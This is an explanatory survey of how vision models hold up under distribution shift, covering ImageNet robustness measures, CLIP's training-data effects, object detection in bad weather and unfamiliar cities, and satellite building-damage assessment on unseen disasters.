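A comparison like this needs a way to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% on ImageNet to 75% on a new set, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the new set, but it has also lost 14 points instead of 5. Taori and colleagues therefore ask how far a model's score is above what its ordinary accuracy would predict. They call this effective robustness:

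ρ = acc_new − β(acc_ordinary)

Here β is the accuracy that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy typically reach on the new test set. The researchers estimate β by fitting a line to the accuracies of 78 standard models, after stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. For an example, the straight line from Recht and colleagues is close enough. By that line, a standard model with 76% on ImageNet should score 1.11 × 76 − 20.2, or 64.2%, on ImageNetV2. A model that scores 68% instead has an effective robustness of 3.8 points.

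A training method can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate. For example, if it lowers ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 66%, the expected accuracy on ImageNetV2 falls to 53.1%. If the model scores 58% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 4.9 points, but it is less accurate than a standard model on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new set compared with the same model without the method.

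In this study, methods developed for altered images rarely helped with unmodified ones. Among models not trained in the standard way, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial examples, pictures with tiny changes designed to fool a model, the correlation was −0.05. Some corruptions, such as blur and changed brightness, predicted the results better than others, but training on them did not produce substantial effective robustness on the new photographs.

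One exception was combining AugMix with DeepAugment, which gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Another was training models to resist adversarial examples, which gave an average gain of 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames, scored by the worst of several neighbouring frames. But these models were less accurate on the worst frames than models without this training, by 8.5 points on average for ResNet-50 models.

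Training on much larger collections was the only approach that helped on several sets of unmodified pictures, and its effect was small and inconsistent. One network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while another trained on 300 million pictures collected by Google had −0.2. Size alone did not seem to be the cause of the improvement, because networks trained on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet were less accurate on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but had the same effective robustness.

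Some researchers use "effective robustness" to mean the ratio of the two accuracies, which can reverse a conclusion. On the ImageNetV2 line, a model with 60% on ImageNet scores 46.4% and one with 80% scores 68.6%. Both have zero effective robustness by Taori's definition, but the first keeps 77% of its accuracy and the second 86%. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) found that as small vision transformers trained longer, the ratio rose while effective robustness by Taori's definition fell.

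### Accuracy on the line

The straight line on ImageNetV2 might have appeared only because the new test set closely copies the old one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for similar lines elsewhere, using more than 3,000 models, including neural networks and older methods such as logistic regression. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the new test set that a straight line explains, after the researchers stretched both accuracy scales near 0% and 100%.

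| Training pictures | New pictures | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | A new set collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, models without pretraining | 0.536 |

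Changing a model's size, training time or number of training pictures generally moved it along the line without lifting it above. The theoretical bound from Ben-David and colleagues only limits how low accuracy on the new data can be and does not predict such a pattern.

Models can lose a lot of accuracy even when R² is high. On ImageNetV2, the line fits almost perfectly, and every model on it loses accuracy. The line still helps in choosing between models, because the one that does best on familiar pictures will probably also do best on the new ones.

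Miller and colleagues found three cases in which this fails or works less well:

- **Tissue samples from a new hospital.** Networks that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from the new one. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it.
- **Certain digital alterations.** With random pixel noise, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicted accuracy on altered pictures much less well than it did with fog.
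- **Another division of the wildlife photographs.** The relation was weaker when the researchers used a different split into training and test pictures.

Pretraining can also create a second line. On the wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on wildlife, but on the satellite images both groups followed the same one. So someone choosing a model for a new place can't assume that a line exists. To check, they need labelled pictures from that place and several models to run on them.

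### Why image-text models do better

CLIP was the first widely used model to score far above the line on several test sets. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web and introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They compared its largest version with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet's labels and classified each picture by matching it to one of the written class names.

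| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is 5.7 points, measured from the straight line described above. The gap between CLIP and ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A is inflated because those images were selected using a model closely related to ResNet-101. ObjectNet's images were not selected this way, and CLIP still scored 40 points higher than ResNet-101 on them.

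Radford and colleagues then trained a new last layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labels. Its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. Adapting a model to one dataset can therefore reduce its robustness.

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in its training pictures, its use of captions and its training method, and any of these could explain the gain. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated their effects in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. For part of ImageNet, they recovered the text that people had posted with the photographs on Flickr. A CLIP model trained on these photographs and texts was no more robust than an ordinary classifier with the same accuracy. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its more diverse training pictures, and that the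 captions and the training method contribute little or nothing.

That leaves two explanations for why diverse training pictures help. A model may learn from them what an object looks like in general, so that it also recognises the object in conditions missing from those pictures. Or the web pictures used to train CLIP may include sketches, paintings and odd photographs like those in the test sets, in which case the test pictures are not out-of-distribution for CLIP.

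Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2024) tested the second explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* For each test picture, they found the most similar ImageNet training picture, then removed every picture from LAION, a collection of captioned web pictures, that was even more similar to the test picture. The remaining LAION pictures were then no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's are. CLIP models trained on them were less accurate on some test sets, but their accuracy stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test pictures can't explain most of CLIP's advantage.

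This kind of pruning removes the sketches that most resemble a test picture but can leave many other sketches in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore removed whole styles in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025). They divided part of LAION into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings and paintings, then trained CLIP models on each group and on mixtures of the two. Models trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions than models also trained on renditions. They conclude that the robustness to new styles that models appear to gain from training on web pictures is largely an illusion.

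The results of the two pruning experiments are consistent. A model needs to have seen the test picture's style in training, but not a close match to the picture itself. Both experiments also support the finding by Fang and colleagues that the training pictures matter most.

The experiment on styles removed drawings and paintings, so it doesn't explain CLIP's advantage on ObjectNet, which consists of ordinary photographs. The web's many casual pictures of household objects from odd angles may help in the same way, but the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't test conditions that are rare on the web, such as a particular kind of collapsed building seen from a satellite.

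### Current models and what the test sets can still measure

A model can score high on these sets without being trained on captions. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained DINOv3 on web images without using captions or labels. To test it, they kept the network fixed and trained only a final layer on ImageNet. They tested the earlier DINOv2 and Meta's image-text model Perception Encoder the same way.

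| Test set | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 87.3% | 88.4% | 89.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 79.5% | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| ObjectNet | 66.4% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 65.4% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 81.1% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7% | 86.9% | 89.0% |

DINOv3 scored about one point higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet, but about 13 points higher on ObjectNet and 10 points higher on ImageNet-R, so a developer who tested only on ImageNet would have missed most of the improvement.

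Perception Encoder does even better on some test sets when it chooses among written class names instead of using a last layer trained on ImageNet. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), who developed it, report that it then reaches 88.2% on ObjectNet and 92.6% on ImageNet-A, but only 85.4% on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues saw a similar pattern with CLIP.

The best models therefore have little room left to improve on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The same is probably true of ImageNetV2, even though scores there are near 82%. Shankar and colleagues found that counting every valid label as correct raised models' scores by a median of 8.9 points, and a similar increase would put today's best models near the lower end of the trained people's scores. There is somewhat more room to improve on ObjectNet, and the most on the sketches.

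Models may also score high on these sets because they were trained on the same pictures. ImageNetV2 came from Flickr and ImageNet-A from Flickr and other public websites, so web-scale training sets may include some of these photographs. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this problem and put a red border one pixel wide around every ObjectNet picture, which makes copies easier to find.

Not every model in use scores as well as the largest ones. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP designed to be more robust classified only 34% of ImageNet-A images correctly, fewer than the ordinary CLIP model in the same test. BLIP-2, which connects an image network to a language model, was poor at outlining objects in ImageNet-A images.

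Kim and colleagues' method for adapting CLIP during use beat the best competing adaptation method by 0.7 to 1.7 points on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a smaller lead than it had on ImageNet-C.

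## Object detection in real weather, at night and in new places

Simulated fog and darkness may not resemble real fog and darkness, so researchers also test detectors on photographs taken in fog, rain and snow, and at night. Others test them in places missing from the training images, such as another forest or city. In real photographs, however, several things usually change at once. For example, streets have different traffic at night than by day, and annotators make more mistakes when they can hardly see the objects.

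### Trained by day, tested in bad weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people. The training set was 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of driving videos from the United States. The team then tested the detectors, without further training, on other clear images from BDD100K and on images of fog, rain, snow and night from ACDC, a Swiss collection. Three of the detectors belong to the YOLO family, which predicts all boxes in one pass. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, a transformer.

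The table gives mean average precision (mAP) at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The last column gives the share of clear-weather mAP that each detector kept, averaged over the four bad conditions.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Relative drop at night | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9% | 60.0% | 45.2% | 47.0% | 27.8% | 50.4% | 80.4% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0% | 66.9% | 50.5% | 51.4% | 31.6% | 52.8% | 74.8% |
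| YOLO11m | 68.2% | 68.8% | 51.7% | 51.6% | 31.7% | 53.6% | 74.7% |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2% | 60.8% | 42.5% | 46.1% | 25.6% | 57.5% | 72.6% |
| DETR | 27.9% | 27.1% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 10.4% | 62.9% | 68.6% |

The headline drop of up to 62.90% at night is a relative figure for DETR, which lost only 17.6 points because its starting score was low. YOLO11m lost 36.5 points.

Mahin and colleagues rank the detectors by the share of mAP they kept, which puts Faster R-CNN first. But YOLO11m had the highest mAP in every kind of weather, though only slightly at night, so it would be the better choice for a car. DETR's last place is weak evidence against transformers, because all five detectors were trained with the same learning rate, ten times the one DETR's developers used, and DETR was already poor in clear weather.

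Buses and trucks account for half the weight in each average, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. At night, YOLO11m's average precision fell by 91% for trucks and 78% for buses, but by 35% for people and 22% for cars. For cars and people only, its mAP fell from 73.5% to 53.5%, a relative drop of 27%, compared with the published 54%.

Fog barely reduced detection accuracy in this experiment, and Faster R-CNN improved. This probably has more to do with the images than with fog, since the foggy scenes come from different streets than the clear ones and contain just 23 buses. The rain figures also have a problem, because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images, but ACDC has only 1,000 with labels.

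They also measured the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a program groups the predicted boxes by confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct boxes, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of boxes in its group. The YOLO detectors' ECE was about 0.01 to 0.02 in all conditions. Faster R-CNN's rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night.

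However, a low ECE can hide overconfidence. Suppose a detector draws 900 boxes with 1% confidence, of which 1% are right, and 100 boxes with 80% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its ECE is only 0.02, although its confidence is 20 percentage points too high for the boxes that a car would act on. ECE also leaves out objects for which the detector drew no box.

### The same routes in good and bad weather

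BDD100K and ACDC differ in country and camera as well as weather, so comparing images within ACDC gives a closer comparison. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues (2021) drove routes in Switzerland in fog, rain or snow, or at night, and drove the same routes again on clear days. They matched the two recordings by GPS and labelled 4,006 images from the bad conditions, about 1,000 for each, and 1,503 from clear days.

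Annotators took 3.3 hours on average to label the pixels of one bad-weather image. They first labelled what they could recognise, then used the clear image and the video to fill in what they could not. BDD100K's annotators labelled bad-weather images the same way as clear ones, and Sakaridis and colleagues consider the pixel labels for those bad-weather images unreliable.

The researchers trained Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes, the clear-day street scenes from the corruption experiments, and tested it on ACDC. For comparison, they trained other copies on ACDC images of each condition. The table again gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

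| ACDC test images | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on the same condition in ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Snow | 29.2% | 41.9% |
| Rain | 23.9% | 35.9% |
| Fog | 19.7% | 28.9% |
| Night | 14.4% | 27.9% |

Night was again the worst condition, with a relative drop of 44% from clear days on the same set of routes. Training on night images nearly doubled the score, so the images held much information that the daylight detector did not use. The detector did better in snow than on clear days, but the snow itself is unlikely to be the reason. Each condition has its own streets and traffic, which may explain differences of a few points between rows.

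Night lowered accuracy most in both studies, but fog was harmless in one and second worst in the other. When Sakaridis and colleagues tested a segmentation network, snow was second worst. Which kind of daytime weather lowers accuracy most therefore seems to depend on the task and the particular images.

Darkness may explain only part of the loss at night for the segmentation network, DeepLabv3+. When trained on Cityscapes, it had a mean IoU of 25.0% on night images, compared with 59.2% when trained on ACDC's night images. A third copy, trained only on ACDC's rainy daytime images, reached 46.0% at night. Like the night images, those were taken on Swiss streets with the same camera, so a good part of the gap between 25.0% and 59.2% may come from the place and the camera, although training on rain may have helped too.

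Training on labelled images of bad weather was the most dependable remedy. HRNet, another segmentation network, scored 35.3% on ACDC after training on Cityscapes alone and 74.8% after training on both datasets, with no loss of accuracy in clear weather. Training one network on all four bad conditions also generally worked better than training a separate network for each.

Adapting a detector with unlabelled images was less dependable. One well-known method lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on ACDC from 20.8% to 19.8%, while the best raised it to 25.9%. Sakaridis and colleagues used the settings that earlier researchers had chosen for rendered fog, which may not suit real weather.

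### A confidence threshold for each kind of weather

A score such as mAP covers all confidence thresholds, but a car has to use one. If the threshold is too high, the detector misses people. If it is too low, the car brakes for shadows. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, leave the detector unchanged and set a separate threshold for each weather condition. The method is called conformal risk control:

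1. Collect n labelled images of one condition, such as fog.
2. For each possible threshold τ, compute the share of objects that the detector misses in each image, and average these shares to get R(τ).
3. Choose the highest threshold that satisfies n/(n+1) × R(τ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α, where α is the share of misses the user will accept.

The second term is a safety margin for small samples. With α = 20%, the average miss rate may be at most 19.2% on a sample of 100 images and 16% on a sample of 20.

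The expected share of missed objects in a new image is at most α. This holds only if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, which roughly means that both come from the same pool in random order. Images of a snowstorm in another city, or of one heavier than any in the calibration images, break this condition. The guarantee is also an average over images, so a detector can meet it and still miss every object in some of them.

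Taylor and colleagues tested the method with YOLOv8x and α = 20% on BDD100K and on DAWN, a collection of 1,027 real traffic images taken in fog, rain, snow and sand.

| Test images | Objects missed with one threshold | False alarms per image with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| DAWN | 25% in fog, above the limit | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K at night | 28–36%, threshold set on clear days | 43–117 |

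Setting a separate threshold for each condition brought misses back within the limit in all of them. At night, however, this caused up to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to react to. The detector hardly separates real objects from background in the dark, and lowering the threshold cannot fix that.

Between 11% and 18% of objects got no matching box at any threshold, so no threshold can keep misses to 10%. The car also has to know which weather it is in, and the researchers could not reliably identify fog from the camera image.

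They therefore propose letting the user state how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being a real object, keeping it adds 1 − p false alarms on average, while dropping it adds p misses, which count as λp false alarms. Keeping it is better when p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 10% for λ = 9. Separate thresholds for each weather condition gave no real improvement over a single one when false alarms and weighted misses were added together.

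The proposal needs accurate probabilities, and fog makes these less accurate too. In DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability of about 9% of being real objects were real.

### Radar, lidar and thermal cameras

If a camera image lacks the information needed to detect an object, another sensor may supply it. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and radar with radio waves, so neither needs daylight. But fog droplets and snowflakes reflect laser light, and lidar can register them as obstacles. Radar waves are much longer and pass through fog easily, but radar gives a coarse picture in which a pedestrian is hard to tell from a post. A thermal camera registers the heat a body gives off, so it works in complete darkness, although a person stands out less on a street that is nearly as warm.

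Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues compared cameras, lidar, radar and a near-infrared camera with its own light source in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), recording with all of them on the same drives over more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe. Extreme weather was too rare in the recordings to train on, so they trained their detection network on clear weather and tested it in fog and snow. The network relies less on a sensor wherever that sensor's signal carries little information. It was more accurate than a camera-only detector in clear weather, fog and snow.

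This design is stronger than comparing day with night because all the sensors faced the same scene at the same moment, so differences in traffic or place cannot explain the result. But the extra sensors also helped in clear weather, so the improvement in fog does not measure how much of the accuracy lost to bad weather they recovered.

Radar on its own is no solution, and the radar-only car in the IIHS comparison was the worst performer in daylight.

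### Neighbouring video frames

A detector can fail even when the weather and place stay the same. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) tested models on single video frames, each grouped with up to ten frames on either side. People removed any neighbouring frames that looked noticeably different. A model counted as correct only if it was correct on every frame in the group.

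When models were scored on their worst result across many video frames instead of on a single frame, median accuracy fell by 16 points on one collection of videos and by 10 on another. For three object detectors, the median drop in mAP was 14 points, and some of the errors were misplaced boxes. The worst-frame score can never be higher than the single-frame score, so these drops measure how inconsistent the models are across frames, not how much less accurate they are on video overall.

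Such flicker is less dangerous in a car with a tracker than in a system that judges single photographs.

### Wildlife cameras in new places

Biologists leave cameras in the wild that take a picture when something moves. Each camera photographs the same background for months, so a network can easily learn the background along with the animals. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona used pictures from 20 of these cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from some of the cameras and tested it on new pictures from the same cameras and from others.

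The classifier was wrong on 19% of pictures from cameras used in training and 41% of pictures from new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. This removed most of the background, but the error rate still more than doubled at new cameras, so the background is not the whole explanation. Viewing angle, distance and the night-time flash also differ from camera to camera. Detectors lost less accuracy at new cameras, with one typical model's mAP falling from 77% to 70%.

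*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test, with networks trained on pictures from 243 cameras around the world. At 48 new cameras, accuracy was 71.6%, only 4 points lower than at the training cameras. Macro-F1, which counts rare species as much as common ones, fell from 47.0% to 31.0%. The accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a park that wants to count its rarest animals. The macro-F1 figure is less certain, though, because some rare species appear in very few pictures.

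### An unknown city

The 2026 AI City Challenge set up a similar test for traffic cameras. Teams trained detectors on street images from one US city, and the test images came from both that city and a European one. *DRAFE* (2026), a paper about a detector for the challenge, reports 10,374 training images and 14,868 test images. Participants could not download the full training set or see any of the test images.

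Milestone Systems' *What happens when traffic AI model meets a new city?* (2026) gives separate scores for the two cities. Milestone, a video software company, helped to organise the contest and markets the platform that hosted it. Its reference detector had an mAP of 51.7% in the US city and 29.4% in the European one, a relative drop of 43%. The drop was 55% for small objects and 37% for large ones.

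Milestone tested only two cities but concludes that the drop is not specific to them. Its post does not name the detector or give a score for one trained in the European city. Without that score, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the detector's brittleness and how much from European streets being harder, for instance because objects there are smaller or partly hidden.

Participants received only one score for both cities combined, so their results cannot show whether a method helped in the new city specifically. Pham, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection*, won with 47.5%, against 23.2% for their baseline. The next team had 42.8%. The main steps were:

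| Change | Combined mAP |
|---|---|
| Smallest model, eight passes through the training images | 23.2% |
| Smallest model, one pass | 26.7% |
| Largest model, one pass | 34.3% |
| Five passes and light augmentation | 39.3% |
| Pretraining on 40,000 other traffic images | 42.0% |
| Much larger input images at test time, slightly lower confidence threshold | 46.3% |
| Larger input images in training too | 47.5% |

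Pham and colleagues describe the public collections that supplied the pretraining images. One is TSBOW, a 2026 set of 48,000 labelled traffic images taken in sun, rain and snow. Because the collections define vehicle types differently, the researchers replaced every label with "object", so the detector learned to locate objects before it learned to classify them.

They attribute the harm from longer training to memorising the training city, which is plausible, but the combined score is not enough to confirm it. Small differences in their results may also be due to chance. Training with images 880 pixels wide gave 46.3%, 960 pixels gave 43.0% and 1,080 gave 47.5%, with no obvious reason for the dip. Converting all images to greyscale, so that the detector could not rely on colour, raised the score by 0.9 points in one comparison, which is less than the differences between these image widths.

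Validation scores were a poor guide to performance on the hidden test images. In *Frozen High-Resolution Inference for Cross-City Object Detection*, Kim (2026) trained a detector on small images and then ran it on larger ones, which raised its combined score from 32.7% to 36.5%. Further training on larger images improved its score on validation images from the US city from 76.7% to 78.9%, but its combined score was 34.7%, lower than without that training. Kim later discovered that the retrained detector had run with a higher confidence threshold, which probably lowered its score somewhat, but the test server had closed before he could repeat the run. A team from the Beijing Institute of Technology described the same difficulty to Milestone, saying that better results on the images they had did not always carry over to the hidden ones.

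## Building damage in disasters the model has not seen

After an earthquake or a storm, rescuers need to know which buildings have collapsed. Satellite images can help, but a damage-mapping model nearly always has to work on a disaster that was not in its training data. The buildings, the season, the satellite and the kind of damage may all be new. An unseen-event test measures a model's accuracy on such a disaster.

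### From two images to a damage map

A typical system starts with one satellite image from before the disaster and one from after it:

1. It finds the outline of each building, called the footprint, in the earlier image, where the buildings are still whole. Alternatively, it takes footprints from an existing map such as OpenStreetMap.
2. A network compares the two images and computes the probability of each damage level at every pixel.
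3. A program averages these probabilities over each footprint and assigns the building the most probable level.

Some models instead classify a small crop around each building, and some also pass information between neighbouring buildings.

Most researchers train and test on xBD, whose satellite images cover 19 disasters, including earthquakes, floods, wildfires, hurricanes and volcanic eruptions. Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response*, give its size as about 425,000 building polygons, half the usual figure of 850,000, probably because they count each building once and not in both images. Annotators gave every building one of four levels. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, list the criteria, which are roughly as follows:

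| Level | Signs in the later image |
|---|---|
| No damage | No water, structural damage or burn marks |
| Minor damage | Partly burnt, roof elements missing, visible cracks, or water around the building |
| Major damage | Part of a wall or roof has collapsed, or water or mud surrounds the building |
| Destroyed | Scorched, completely collapsed, at least partly under water or mud, or gone |

In a flood, the correct damage level for a building depends on what surrounds it. A house with an intact roof counts as damaged if it stands in water.

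The xView2 competition of 2019 made xBD the standard test. Finding the buildings counts for 30% of the competition's score, and grading the damage counts for 70%. The damage score is the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for the four damage levels, so it falls close to zero if a model fails on just one level. The competition's test images came from the same disasters as its training images, so, as *Beyond Static Semantics* (2026) points out, a good score is not evidence that a model can handle a new disaster.

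### Early tests on new disasters

Benson and Ecker (2020), in *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection*, trained two networks on 11 of the xBD disasters, then tested them on new images from those 11 and on images from the other eight. The table shows the xView2 scores.

| Network | Familiar disasters | Unseen disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stream ResNet-50 | 74% | 44% |
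| Dual-HRNet | 75% | 61% |

The two networks had almost the same score on familiar disasters, but their scores differed by 17 points on unseen ones. When the training set included more disasters, they scored 60% and 67% on unseen ones, so part of the drop in scores came from too little variety in the training data.

In unseen disasters, models lose much more accuracy in grading damage than in finding buildings. Benson and Ecker report that in the same test on eight unseen disasters, RescueNet's score for finding buildings fell only from 79% to 77%, but its damage score fell from 60% to 37%. *RescueNet* (2020) also describes the drop in damage assessment as significant. The two middle damage levels, minor and major, are the hardest to grade in new disasters. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) reports that even the model that won the xView2 competition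 did much worse on these levels when training and test disasters did not overlap.

Benson and Ecker also tried two simple remedies. Many networks rescale their internal values using averages computed from the training images. The first remedy recomputes these averages on images of the new disaster, which requires no labels. The second averages the network's weights over the last part of training. Together, the two remedies raised the ResNet-50's score on the eight unseen disasters from 44% to 59%, and Dual-HRNet's from 61% to 68%. Gains were smaller when the networks trained on more disasters.

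### Judging a building by its neighbours

Damage usually comes in clusters, because neighbouring houses face the same wind, fire or shaking and are often built alike. A model can therefore score well on xBD by recognising a damaged street without examining each building. Guo and colleagues tested nine models for this shortcut, including the xView2 winner, two versions of ChangeOS, and the newer MambaBDA.

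The researchers compared each building in the xBD test set with its neighbours within about 30 metres. Of the 53,850 buildings, 80% had the same damage level as at least three quarters of their neighbours. Only 3.6% had a damage level that clearly differed from their surroundings. A model that misclassified only these buildings would still be more than 96% accurate.

| Measure | Range across the nine models |
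|---|---|
| Macro-F1 over all buildings | 78.6–82.2% |
| Accuracy on buildings that match their neighbours | 94.4–96.1% |
| Damaged buildings among mostly intact ones: share found | 50–68% |
| Intact buildings among mostly damaged ones: share recognised as intact | 57–78% |

All nine models missed a third to half of the isolated damaged buildings. The xView2 winner had the highest macro-F1 but ranked fifth when Guo and colleagues averaged the last two measures. Some of the misses may be labelling mistakes, since a single "damaged" label in an intact street is more likely to be wrong than one among ruins. Isolated damaged buildings may also be harder to see.

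To separate the effect of the surroundings from these other explanations, the researchers cut out 500 intact buildings whose neighbours were also intact and pasted each one, with its pixels unchanged, onto open ground among heavily damaged buildings. They did the reverse with 500 damaged buildings, pasting them among intact ones. They report results for disasters other than floods and for the seven models that do not take footprints as input.

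When researchers moved intact buildings into damaged surroundings, these models labelled 73–87% of them as damaged. The models recognised only 11–23% of damaged buildings moved among intact ones. When the researchers erased the building and left only its damaged surroundings, the models labelled 56–89% of the empty sites as damaged.

Pasted buildings have hard edges, which a model might wrongly classify as damage. That could have inflated the first figure, but it can't explain why the models missed damaged buildings among intact ones. The surroundings are more likely to have caused both errors.

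A building's surroundings explain only some of the misses. Guo and colleagues trained another classifier on crops that show only the building and a four-pixel rim. Moving a building into different surroundings hardly changed this classifier's output, but it still missed 38–46% of isolated destroyed buildings, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings among similarly damaged ones. Isolated damage is rare in the training images and may look different from the wreckage of a whole street.

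Floods are an exception because the surrounding water is part of the definition of damage. Removing the surroundings lowered macro-F1 by 9 points on floods and 1 point on other disasters.

### A remedy that adds evidence from the building

Researchers had already tried to fix the problem with artificial examples. In 2022 another team built xFBD, a set of images in which a single damaged building from the 2018 earthquake in Palu, Indonesia, stands in an otherwise intact scene. The models that Guo and colleagues tested on xFBD found only 1–6% of these buildings. A classifier retrained on such composites found 88%, but it was no better on real buildings that differed from their neighbours. Its macro-F1 on xBD also fell from 78.5% to 77.3%. It had learned to recognise the composites, much as some augmentation methods improve scores on ImageNet-C but barely improve them on other tests.

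Guo and colleagues propose a plug-in that adds two small classifiers, called experts, to an existing model without changing it. The first uses only the building and a narrow rim around it. The second also uses the surroundings, but half of its training examples pair the building with the surroundings of another building in the same disaster, so the surroundings no longer reliably indicate the right answer. Buildings that differ from their neighbours also appear five times as often as usual in the second expert's training.

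The plug-in multiplies the three probabilities for each damage level and picks the level with the highest product:

chosen level = the c that maximises p₁(c) × p₂(c) × p₃(c)

Suppose there are only two damage levels, "damaged" and "intact", and the existing model estimates a 30% probability that a building is damaged because the street looks intact. The first expert's estimate is 90% and the second's is 60%. The product for "damaged" is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.162, and for "intact" it is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.028, so the plug-in predicts "damaged". A single confident expert can reverse the existing model's prediction. For floods, the system uses the existing model alone.

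With the plug-in, the share of relocated intact buildings labelled damaged fell from 73–87% to 27–44%. The share of relocated damaged buildings recognised as damaged rose from 11–23% to 42–54%. The gains were smaller on real xBD buildings, where macro-F1 rose by 0.3 to 2.1 points and errors on buildings that differ from their neighbours fell by 8–18%.

Combining any three models tends to help, so the researchers also tried replacing the experts with two ordinary classifiers. This raised macro-F1 as much as the experts did, but results hardly changed for buildings that differ from their neighbours. The design of the experts therefore matters for those buildings.

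Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Three of the nine models detected slightly fewer isolated damaged buildings with the plug-in than without it, and all nine still missed more than a third of these buildings.

### İslahiye: an earthquake absent from training

The earthquakes of February 2023 heavily damaged İslahiye, a town in southern Türkiye. The town is a hard test for a model that relies on a building's surroundings to judge its damage, because 43% of the town's damaged or destroyed buildings stand among intact ones, compared with 10% in the xBD disasters other than floods. Guo and colleagues tested three of the models on 2,496 buildings there, using images taken six weeks before the earthquakes and one day after. Of these buildings, 2,320 were intact, 104 damaged and 72 destroyed.

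| Model | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 with plug-in | Destroyed buildings found | Found with plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeOS | 34.6% | 49.1% | 1.4% | 32.4% |
| MambaBDA | 48.1% | 51.7% | 31.9% | 41.2% |
| xView2 winner | 46.7% | 51.5% | 30.6% | 42.1% |

This version of ChangeOS had scored 80.7% on xBD. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the İslahiye labels have three levels and xBD has four. Damage is also rarer in İslahiye, at 7% of buildings, which tends to lower precision and therefore F1. But even within İslahiye, ChangeOS did hardly better than a program that labelled every building intact, which would have a macro-F1 of 32.1%. ChangeOS's 1.4% corresponds to one destroyed building out of 72.

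The plug-in helped all three models, though its experts had not been trained on this earthquake either. Even with the plug-in, the models missed more than half of the destroyed buildings.

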